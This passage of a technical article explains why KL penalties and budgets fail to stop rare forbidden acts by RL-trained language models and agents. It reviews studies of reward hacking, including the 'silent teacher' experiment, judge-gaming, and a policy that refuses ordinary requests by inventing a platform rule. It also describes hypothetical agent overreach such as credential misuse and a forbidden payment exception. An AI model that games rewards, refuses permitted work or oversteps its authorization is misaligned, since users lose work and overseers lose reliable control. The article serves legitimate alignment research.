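$$0.41 \times \ln\frac{0.41}{0.000001} + 0.59 \times \ln\frac{0.59}{0.999999} = 5.30 - 0.31 = 4.99.$$

An agent with a budget of 5 nats can therefore do something in 41% of its episodes that the reference does once in a million. In the other 59% its log ratio is slightly negative, and the average hides the 13 nats that each forbidden episode costs. The same calculation for other cases gives the highest rate that each budget allows:

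| Reference takes the act | Price of always taking it | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 5 nats | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 22% | 80% | always |
| once in a million | 13.8 nats | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| once in a billion | 20.7 nats | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

Even a single nat allows an act that was one in a billion to happen in one episode out of 17.

These are worst cases, in which the agent uses its entire KL budget on the forbidden act. Real agents also use some of it to learn the task and to make stylistic changes that earn no reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two standard training algorithms with the highest reward theoretically possible for a given KL, on a safety task and a summarization task, and both algorithms fell well short. This inefficiency leaves less of the budget for violations, but developers are trying to fix it, and a more efficient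 algorithm would get closer to the figures in the table.

*ARES* (2025) proves that the best policy within a KL budget is also the best policy under a KL penalty with some particular $\beta$, and that a controller which adjusts $\beta$ until the KL meets its target is in effect searching for that value. In the one-in-a-million example, with a reward gap of 1, a budget of 5 nats corresponds to $\beta = 0.074$.

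The fixed penalty and the budget respond differently when the reward changes, however. If the forbidden route earned only 0.01 more than the permitted one, an agent with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.074 would raise its odds of taking the forbidden route by 14%. An agent with a budget of 5 nats and no better use for it would still take that route 41% of the time, because divergence carries no penalty until the budget runs out. A budget protects against very large rewards for misbehavior, which would overwhelm any fixed penalty, but a penalty is better at discouraging violations that gain the agent very little.

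### Per-token averages and whole-episode totals

By the chain rule, the per-token KL terms that training software computes add up to the total for the episode. If $y_{<t}$ stands for everything in the episode before token $t$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

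where the expectation is over episodes that the trained agent produces. The sum covers only tokens that the agent writes. The output of its tools adds nothing, because the environment responds to a given command in the same way whoever issued it.

Whether a KL budget allows a forbidden act depends on the total KL divergence over the episode, not the average per token. Making a one-in-1,000 act certain takes 6.9 nats whether the episode has 100 tokens or 10,000, but the average per token is 0.069 nats in the short episode and 0.0007 in the long one. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats over 24 tokens is a third of a nat per token, which looks generous. Spread over 10,000 tokens, the same 8 nats would make the policy seem to match the reference almost perfectly. In both cases, 8 nats is enough to make an act certain when the reference takes it once in 3,000 episodes.

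Some developers nevertheless divide the KL by the length of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this as one way to deal with how a per-token penalty depends on the way the software splits text into tokens. A rare word split into four tokens can incur a larger penalty than a common word with the same meaning. For an agent, dividing by length creates a worse problem, because the total KL allowed grows with the length of the episode. A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 0.1 nats in a 100-token episode and 16 nats in a 16,000-token one. Sixteen nats is enough for an agent to almost always take an act that the reference takes once in nine million episodes. An agent could also raise its total limit by writing more.

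A rare act can also become common without a large change at any one token. An agent might have to make five choices to misuse a credential: open the configuration folder, read the file, copy the key, try it on the server, and carry on when it works. If the reference makes each choice 6% of the time, it makes all five less than once in a million episodes. Training could make all five certain by adding about 2.8 nats of KL at each choice, and no single choice would look very unusual.

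Measurements of trained models fit this picture of a few decisive tokens in a long, mostly unchanged text. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve competition mathematics problems. Measured token by token with a symmetric relative of KL, one trained version's predictions were nearly identical to the original's at more than 83% of positions, and another's at more than 98%. Swapping a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers as it wrote them progressively recovered the gains from training.

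The 83% figure comes from a run with no KL penalty, so a low average distance per token is not evidence that a penalty is working. The team also found that training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already fairly likely under the original model. This suggests that a model is more likely to reach a rare act through a series of ordinary choices than through one very improbable token, although the evidence comes from mathematics problems, which offer few chances to do anything forbidden.

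Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length on agents that could earn reward by sending empty replies. Starting this habit took some KL, but continuing it added almost none. The researchers kept the total KL limit fixed at 10 or 20 nats and lengthened the conversation, which lowered the average KL per token. In the longer conversations, empty replies were about equally frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats, so the lower average did not make the agents act more like the reference policy.

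## Why an imitation model leaves room for acts its demonstrators would refuse

The odds of a forbidden act after training depend on $p$, the probability that the reference policy assigns to that act. A developer who collects data from careful people hopes that $p$ is close to zero, because those people would refuse. But KL regularization ties the agent to a model of those people, and the model may give the act a much higher probability than they would. Cohen and colleagues examine this gap in an October 2024 paper, which was published in peer-reviewed form in July 2025.

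In the paper's first example, the trusted people never take a certain act, but a model that learned from them takes it 1% of the time. An agent trained to stay close to the model also takes it 1% of the time.

| Distance | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| KL(people to model) | 0.01 nats | Imitation training makes this small |
| KL(agent to model) | 0 | The KL penalty or budget makes this small |
| KL(agent to people) | infinite | The developer cares about this one |

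Both stages of training succeeded, yet the agent still does something the people never do. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that makes two towns at most two miles apart if each is within a mile of a third. However small a tolerance one picks, the imitation model can be within it of the demonstrators, and the agent within it of the imitation model, while the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

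Suppose an imitation model has a 1% chance of taking an act its demonstrators would refuse. An optimizer could then make the act certain with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats. If the demonstrators themselves were the reference, no finite KL budget would allow the act at all.

More data shrinks the 1%, but the KL divergence needed to make the act certain grows slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook estimate, gives an event that has not happened in $n$ tries a probability of $1/(n+2)$. After people have refrained on 10,000 occasions, making the act certain takes 9.2 nats, and after a million occasions it takes 13.8. A hundred times as much data therefore adds 4.6 nats of protection, and that is in the favorable case where the data contain many occasions like the one the agent now faces.

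### Situations the data do not cover

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem deals with the unfavorable case. It assumes an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The predictor treats every computable way of producing the data as a candidate program. A candidate $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Candidates that gave the observed data a low probability lose weight to the others, and the predictor's forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts.

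Suppose the predictor learns from the records of a grants office whose staff always follow the payment procedure. One candidate explanation is "staff follow the procedure". Another is "staff follow the procedure until the payment system first goes down, and after that they do whatever gets payments out". If the system has never gone down, both fit every record equally well, and more records of the same kind would not tell them apart. The second candidate is longer, so it has less weight, but records like these never reduce that weight.

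The proof turns this into a general construction:

1. Take any candidate program and add a switch. Until some event $E$ happens, the program runs as before. Afterwards it searches for actions that earn close to the maximum reward and forecasts those.
2. The switch adds at most $\Delta$ bits, enough to recognize the event, compute the reward and run the search. The modified program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
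3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical forecasts, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every candidate has a modified twin of this kind. When $E$ happens for the first time, the twins together hold more than $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. From then on, all the twins forecast the same reward-seeking behavior. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

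The log ratio of an agent that switches to this policy can never exceed $\Delta \ln 2$, so neither can its KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \ln 2\,\big[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward-seeking policy, $\xi$ the predictor and $h$ the history up to the event. $U$ is the reward function and $v$ is the amount of reward that the policy has to exceed, which can be anything below the maximum. $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and $d$ is a fixed allowance for the search code. (The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$ where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound.)

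If the four terms came to 50 bits, switching would add at most 35 nats of KL. This bound holds for the rest of the agent's life, because the agent incurs the KL of switching only once. It does not depend on what the trusted people would have done after the event. The agent can also copy the reference at a KL of zero until something new happens and then use its whole KL budget.

Cohen and colleagues emphasize that the bound depends on the amount of training data only because fewer simple events remain unseen as data accumulate. They prove that this happens extremely slowly, using events of the form "the clock reaches step $T$". Some very large step numbers, such as ten to the power of a million, have short descriptions, so the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Such a step may come long after any agent has stopped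 running, though, so the proof doesn't show that a simple new event will happen soon. For that, they rely on an analogy with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ also depends on the data, since $\xi(h)$, the probability of the whole history, shrinks as the history grows. But we can choose $v$ to make the product a round number. Rounding down to a power of two guarantees at least half of the maximum reward, and each further binary digit halves the possible shortfall. If the history has a probability of $2^{-n}$ with $n$ around a billion, writing down the exponent takes about 30 bits, or 21 nats. A thousand times as much data would add about seven more nats. So the bound grows with the data, but only about as fast as it does under Laplace's rule.

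### What the idealization limits

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it requires weighing infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Cohen and colleagues present it as the limit of careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that problems at that limit should make developers wary as their models improve. The theorem does not quantify how much probability an actual neural network assigns to the hypothesis that people produce the actions until something new happens and an optimizer produces them afterward, and this remains an open question.

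The theorem also shows only that a policy with high reward and low KL exists. Training still has to find it, and the agent has to be able to plan for reward in a situation it has never met. The paper also assumes that getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, and its scenario is an agent that takes control of the process that issues its rewards. Overreach can happen without such a takeover, as in the case of the blocked grant payment, where any policy that earns the reward breaks the rule.

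None of this makes imitation dangerous by itself. With $\Delta$ at 50 bits, the twins might hold as little as one part in $10^{15}$ of the weight, and an agent that only sampled from the predictor would almost never act on them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not seize control of humanity, since no human has ever done so and an imitator that did would be imitating extremely poorly.

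Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that an imitator might slide from "accomplish X as a human would" to "accomplish X optimally" because the second is often a simpler idea. They reply that the imitator would then have to predict human behavior in most contexts and optimal behavior in a few special ones, which is a cumbersome way to explain a dataset. The twins in the theorem are just as cumbersome, so an imitator rightly gives them little weight. But the theorem only requires that weight to be above zero, because the optimizer can exploit it. The danger therefore comes from optimizing against an imitator, which is what reinforcement learning with a KL term does.

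### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real predictor leaves similar openings, using the open language model Mixtral-8x7B in its base version, which was trained only to predict text. Mixtral was the reference policy and also played a student in a conversation. The agent, which played the teacher, was a small network that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities. After each student reply, a separate model, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

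The KL budget covered the whole conversation. At each token, the network output its own token probabilities and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software then blended those probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that produced that much KL. The budget rose gradually from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats over the first three million of six million training steps.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student sent empty replies, which DistilBERT scored as neutral, worth 0.5 each. Because the agent's reward was the sum of the scores, many neutral exchanges were worth more than a few cheerful ones. If an ordinary exchange took 50 tokens and an empty one took 10, a conversation with room for five ordinary exchanges, worth at most 5 points, could instead hold 25 empty ones, worth 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single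 spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but could not make every reply empty, even though it used nearly all of its budget.

Most of the KL came in the first few replies. Mixtral predicts text by continuing the pattern it has been given, so after several empty replies, another one is likely. Suppose Mixtral gives the first empty reply a probability of one in 1,000, the second one in ten, and every later one 90%. The KL for 25 empty replies then adds up to about 12 nats, nine of them from the first two. If each reply had stayed at one in 1,000, the total would have been 173 nats. This is also why doubling the conversation to 512 tokens with the same budget did not weaken the effect.

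The same mechanism could matter for agents that run commands. The reference policy assigns each action a probability based on a transcript that the agent has been writing. After one out-of-scope command, it may give a second one a higher probability, which would lower the KL penalty for that command. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this, and a reference policy trained on careful work might instead return to good behavior after a slip.

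A KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference model does once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the collected conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data while staying within 10 nats of the model. But this is a guess, since nobody searched the dataset, and text collected in bulk probably contains plenty of broken or half-empty transcripts. Some of the probability that the agent exploited may have come from real data of poor quality, not from the model's uncertainty about good data.

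An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are about two to five points. The only judge was one model, now very old, but the difference is clear in the transcripts, and the ranking follows the size of the budget. The number of training runs is the weaker part of the evidence. There were three at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others.

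The silent teacher is a case of reward hacking. It crossed no user-set boundary, and no unprecedented event triggered it. Cohen and colleagues point out that one step of their argument went untested. In the theorem, reward-seeking behavior is easy to reach because a short program can describe it as reward-seeking, whereas silence was easy to reach in the experiment because it is a simple pattern under any reward, and it happened to score well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a predictor leaves some probability on simple patterns and that an optimizer will find them. It doesn't show that current models give probability to optimal plans because they are optimal.

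### Would another distance do better?

Someone who blames KL might turn to total variation distance, which has some intuitive appeal because under a limit of 5% no event can become more than five percentage points likelier than under the reference.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a total variation limit does worse than KL, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are the ones that maximize reward. If the best policy within the limit raised the probability of some other action, moving a little of that probability to a reward-maximizing action would earn more reward. The move would not increase the total variation, because the reduction at the first action at least offsets any increase at the second. So the original policy could not have been the best.

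This is a bad property if the aim is to avoid maximizing reward. An agent with a 5% limit can use the exception option in one episode out of 20 even if the grants staff never use it. A KL limit measured from the staff themselves would rule that out.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL regularization but changing the reference to an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also weighs many candidate descriptions of the demonstrator, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it, instead of averaging their forecasts. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

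Suppose three candidates remain for how the grants staff respond to a missing signature:

| | Stop and report | Use the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 100% | 0% |
| Candidate B | 99% | 1% |
| Candidate C | 97% | 3% |
| Equal-weight average | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Lowest value | 97% | 0% |

An agent regularized to the average could make the exception with certainty on a KL budget of 4.3 nats. If the reference uses the lowest probabilities instead, no finite budget allows the exception, and the imitator asks in the remaining 3% of cases.

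A candidate stays in the leading set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. As long as the true description of the demonstrators is in the set, the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives an action is no higher than the true probability. The agent's KL from this cautious reference is therefore at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators themselves, so limiting the KL from the reference also limits the KL from the demonstrators. This closes the gap in the coin example. If $\alpha$ is a hundredth of the true description's initial weight, the true description stays in the set forever with at least 99% probability. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as a move from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do".

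The guarantee is absolute only for acts that the demonstrators never take. If they take an act once in a million episodes, a KL budget of 5 nats still allows the trained policy to take it in up to 41% of episodes. Offices occasionally make exceptions, so this is a serious limitation for preventing overreach.

An agent that finds a file like .env.old should ask about it. Some people would treat the file as trash and others wouldn't, so the candidates would disagree and the agent would check. An agent that never asks also uses up its budget. If the candidates' lowest probabilities for each action add up to 97%, deciding alone uses at least 0.03 nats, or 3 nats over 100 such decisions. So the agent needs permission to decline to act. The designers also have to decide how much reward an interrupted task gets. If it gets none, the agent has a reason to act on its own whenever the budget allows.

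#### How many questions?

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator in a toy simulation of a travel agency, where a human expert recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular random mix of restaurants and quits if they notice a different mix. The imitator started with about half a million candidate descriptions of the expert. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

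They also prove that the questions become rarer over time, since the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. But the proven limit on that sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for the travel agency, so the theorem is almost no help in predicting how many questions to expect in practice. Another theorem, on the imitator acting without any reward, bounds how likely a bad event becomes if the demonstrator would rarely have caused it. That bound is also weak unless the event is extremely rare. The theory is unusual in covering settings that never reset. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the learner could start afresh after a mistake, which is impossible if it has deleted the only copy of the credentials.

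Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum, where the main dispute was whether a powerful system would ask a manageable number of questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a bad case with $N$ descriptions of a person, only one of them correct. If the wrong ones make their catastrophic errors on different occasions, the system may have to ask about $N$ times. Cohen agreed that this was possible and that his own bound on the number of questions was worse. He thought the case far-fetched, because most wrong descriptions would make ordinary mistakes early and be ruled out quickly.

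Christiano worried about wrong descriptions that avoid ordinary mistakes well. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the correct description were 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. The treacherous descriptions could then outweigh the correct one by a factor of $2^{100}$, and asking a number of questions proportional to that factor would be unworkable. Cohen expected the treacherous description to be longer, since a treacherous program has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. They did not settle the disagreement, and nobody knows how to measure these lengths for a real model. Cohen's better point may be that one question can expose many wrong descriptions at once if they all deviate on the same occasion. There is some reason to expect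 this, because some moments are more valuable for deviating than others.

Christiano also objected to the amount of computation required. Efficient systems will probably run one model most of the time, but this imitator has to run every leading candidate model. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate it, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so they could not test it. The obvious substitute would be a group of separately trained models that asks for help when its members disagree. Earlier experiments with simulated driving and similar tasks found that deferring in this way made imitators more robust. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because its members might share a blind spot. Models trained on the same text could all favor the same wrong action with equal confidence, and the group would then not ask for help.

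Like *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) looks to supervisors for safety. It observes that learning by trial and error works only where no single mistake is too harmful, and studies when access to a supervisor allows a formal guarantee against irreparable harm.

#### Tasks the demonstrators could not do

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to Cohen and colleagues' paper. One thought the plan would work until somebody wanted an AI to do something that people could not do themselves. Another argued that rewards extend to new situations better than behavior does, because people can recognize that a chess game is won or that malaria is cured even if no person would have thought of some of the steps. This commenter saw a lot to gain from letting AI systems pursue ordinary goals in ways people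 would not.

The objection fairly describes what the method gives up, and Cohen and colleagues largely concede it. They expect "decently-superhuman performance" and don't claim that their approach allows the best performance possible. For an agent doing office work or maintaining software, the loss may be small, since people already know how to do most of what it is asked to do. The objection also fails to distinguish abnormal means that stay within the rules, such as a surprising chess move, from those that break them, such as paying out a grant with one signature.

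## What happens when optimization is strong

In Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher experiment, one optimizer found bad behavior within a KL budget. Other experiments track how the true quality of a model's output changes as training moves it away from the reference, and test whether a KL penalty improves the result.

This work goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment so that the true reward could be measured. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences to supply the proxy reward. They then trained a policy against each small model and scored its answers with both models.

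The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of KL(policy to reference), the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It came later for larger proxies and for proxies trained on more data.

Gao and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty. The policy then reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its true score at that KL was no better. In effect, the penalty was like stopping training earlier. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty limits how far a policy drifts but doesn't improve its true score at a given distance. A developer who cannot see the true score also has no direct way to tell where it peaks.

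### A KL sweep against a judge model

Language models now do much of the grading in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the older setup with such graders. The open model gpt-oss-120b served as the true judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges.

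The KL test used a 14-billion-parameter judge, the largest of those that scored answers without reasoning first. Its agreement with the true judge on held-out answers was about 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so it was a good imitation by the usual standard. The test trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking. Training against this kind of judge typically pushed the judge's score up to the maximum, while the true judge's score rose and then dropped.

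Two details of the training algorithm, GRPO, may have weakened the penalty. Liu and colleagues' objective puts the KL estimate in the training loss, a placement that Shah and colleagues showed produces updates for the opposite direction of KL. GRPO also divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation, so the penalty's weight in the judge's original points is $\beta$ times that standard deviation. The penalty therefore weakens as the answers converge on the top score. If eight answers all score between 8.8 and 9, the standard deviation is at most about 0.1, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like a weight of at most about 0.01.

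Liu and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring earned high marks even from the true judge. But when the researchers read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented platform policy against writing text, and then adding a note praising its own refusal. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. When another model supplies the "true" score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a curve that never falls might only mean that the policy's outputs mislead both judges.

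### Where the drift leads

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty sometimes made a large difference. The researchers trained small models on two kinds of task. For general requests, a reward model provided the training score, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers. For grade-school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, given the correct solution, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a program separately checked the final answer.

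| Training | General requests, 3B policy: win rate | Math, 0.5B policy: correct | Math, 1.5B policy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger math policy lost nearly all its ability. Policies added surplus brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge. A KL weight of 0.05 prevented the collapse but barely helped the smaller policy. Only the 0.5B results are averaged over several runs.

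The conflict with Liu and colleagues may come partly from the algorithm. The math runs also put the KL estimate in the loss, but they used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept its strength. The type of hack may matter too. An answer full of stray brackets contains many tokens that are improbable under the reference, so its KL is high.

The method in the bottom row has no KL term. It rests on the idea that a proxy is often wrong where it changes abruptly. If a few brackets lift a wrong answer's rating from 1 to 5, the rating has jumped while the true quality has stayed the same. So the method steers training away from steep regions by maximizing

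$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At each step, the software computes the gradient, makes a tiny trial move along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients reveals where the slope is getting steeper, and the update corrects for it.

The supporting theorem assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. The researchers also warn that the method might favor a region that is flat but wrong. This limitation is serious for overreach because an agent that pays a grant through the forbidden exception option earns full marks however it words the command, so the reward around that act is flat.

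#### Distrusting fragile scores

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at individual answers instead. Training reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a reward model that gets the sign of that difference wrong can reinforce a bad answer. Ono and colleagues therefore measure how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped:

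$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $A$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies $A$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error it guards against. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.5 above average and whose representation is at distance 2 from the group average has $\Delta = 0.5/2 = 0.25$, so its $A$ is multiplied by 0.6. An answer only 0.1 above average at the same distance has $\Delta = 0.1/2 = 0.05$ and a multiplier of −1, so training pushes against it.

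The researchers compared this with ordinary training on a summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and three KL weights. A larger reward model, not used to train the policy, compared its summaries with human-written ones. At a KL weight of 0.01, the policy won 15.7% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after training with the new method. The new method also did better at 0.005. At 0.001, true reward collapsed under both, so Ono and colleagues consider their method a complement to the KL penalty, not a replacement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the new method did no better than ordinary training (66.0% against 66.9%). The researchers also used the larger reward model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

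Under ordinary training at a weight of 0.01, the true score peaked at a KL of around 100 nats and then fell. A KL of 100 nats is large enough for a policy to always take an act that the reference takes once in $10^{43}$ episodes. So on this task, a limit tight enough to keep rare acts rare would have ended training long before the true score peaked. Even a policy stopped exactly at the peak would have scored lower than the new method.

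#### Following a trusted direction

The clearest argument that direction matters more than size comes from a preliminary workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward on problems with the loophole removed.

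The main direction in which training had changed the model's weights shifted more between steps 20 and 80 in a run that hacked the reward than in a clean run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the directions at those two steps had a similarity of about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train briefly on clean examples with ordinary supervised learning.
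2. Find the few directions that account for most of the resulting change in the weights.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions.

All runs had a KL weight of 0.001. These are the true rewards:

| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
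| Trusted directions (five) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. Gradient regularization slowed the hacking but did not stop it, perhaps because a loophole that works every time is the kind of flat, wrong region its designers warned about. Deng and colleagues did not vary the KL weight, so they did not test a strong penalty.

Of these three methods, trusted directions looks the most relevant to overreach. The other two rely on signs that the proxy is unreliable, but a completion check on the grant payment is an entirely reliable test of whether the money went out. Trusted directions, like the reference policy, come from examples of good work. Whether they would exclude an unauthorized command, as opposed to a math shortcut, probably depends on whether the clean examples include situations where the agent could have issued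 such a command.

### Exploits that many tasks share

Under ideal training with a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail reward keeps the relative probabilities of successful answers the same as in the reference policy. Li and colleagues studied how ordinary training departs from this, in a setting small enough to compute everything exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. A faulty verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the verifier's error rate.

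Suppose the verifier accepts "77" on one of 64 problems. Reinforcing it there also makes it more likely on the other 63, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. But "77" earns nothing on those problems, so training on them makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts "77" on all 64 problems, training on the other problems no longer offsets the increase.

| Wrong answer accepted on | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Accuracy |
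|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| One problem each | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The bottom row averages ten runs whose shares ranged from 2% to 56%, so on its own it is weak evidence of amplification. With three times the learning rate, the share rose above its starting value in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. A standard version of GRPO gave a similar rise. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the difference between shared and unshared exploits disappeared.

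Adding a KL penalty can make exploits more common. Training without the penalty made wrong answers that pass on only one problem less common than they were under the reference policy. A penalty weight of 0.3 brought their share back up to the reference policy's rate and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The drop in accuracy is about what the odds formula predicts. At $\beta = 0.3$, training multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by 28, which is too little to make accepted answers likely on problems that the starting model almost never solved. Applying the formula to the starting model's probability of giving the intended answer on each problem yields an average accuracy of about 82%. So the penalty worked as designed, and accuracy fell because the optimum of the penalized objective is less accurate.

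Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise produce. Whether the penalty reduces or increases overreach may depend on how many tasks a shortcut works in. An administrator's password or a command that skips a confirmation can get an agent past obstacles in many tasks, and a checker that tests only for completion never rejects it. Such shortcuts resemble the wrong answer that is accepted on all 64 problems, so a penalty might reduce their use toward the reference's rate, though not below it.

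The same reasoning applies to which checks to add first. The researchers started with a verifier that accepted both shared and unshared wrong answers, then compared two repairs that each removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing the unshared ones gave 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

### Rewards with extreme values

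The experiments so far use scores with a fairly limited range. When a reward can occasionally be enormous, even keeping the KL divergence tiny gives no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards whose errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Formally, $e^{sx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $s > 0$. Suppose a grader's error on the reference policy's answers exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Then one answer in 10,000 has an error above 100, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. If the probability were instead $e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, one answer in 22,000 would have an error above 10, and an error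 above 100 would practically never happen.

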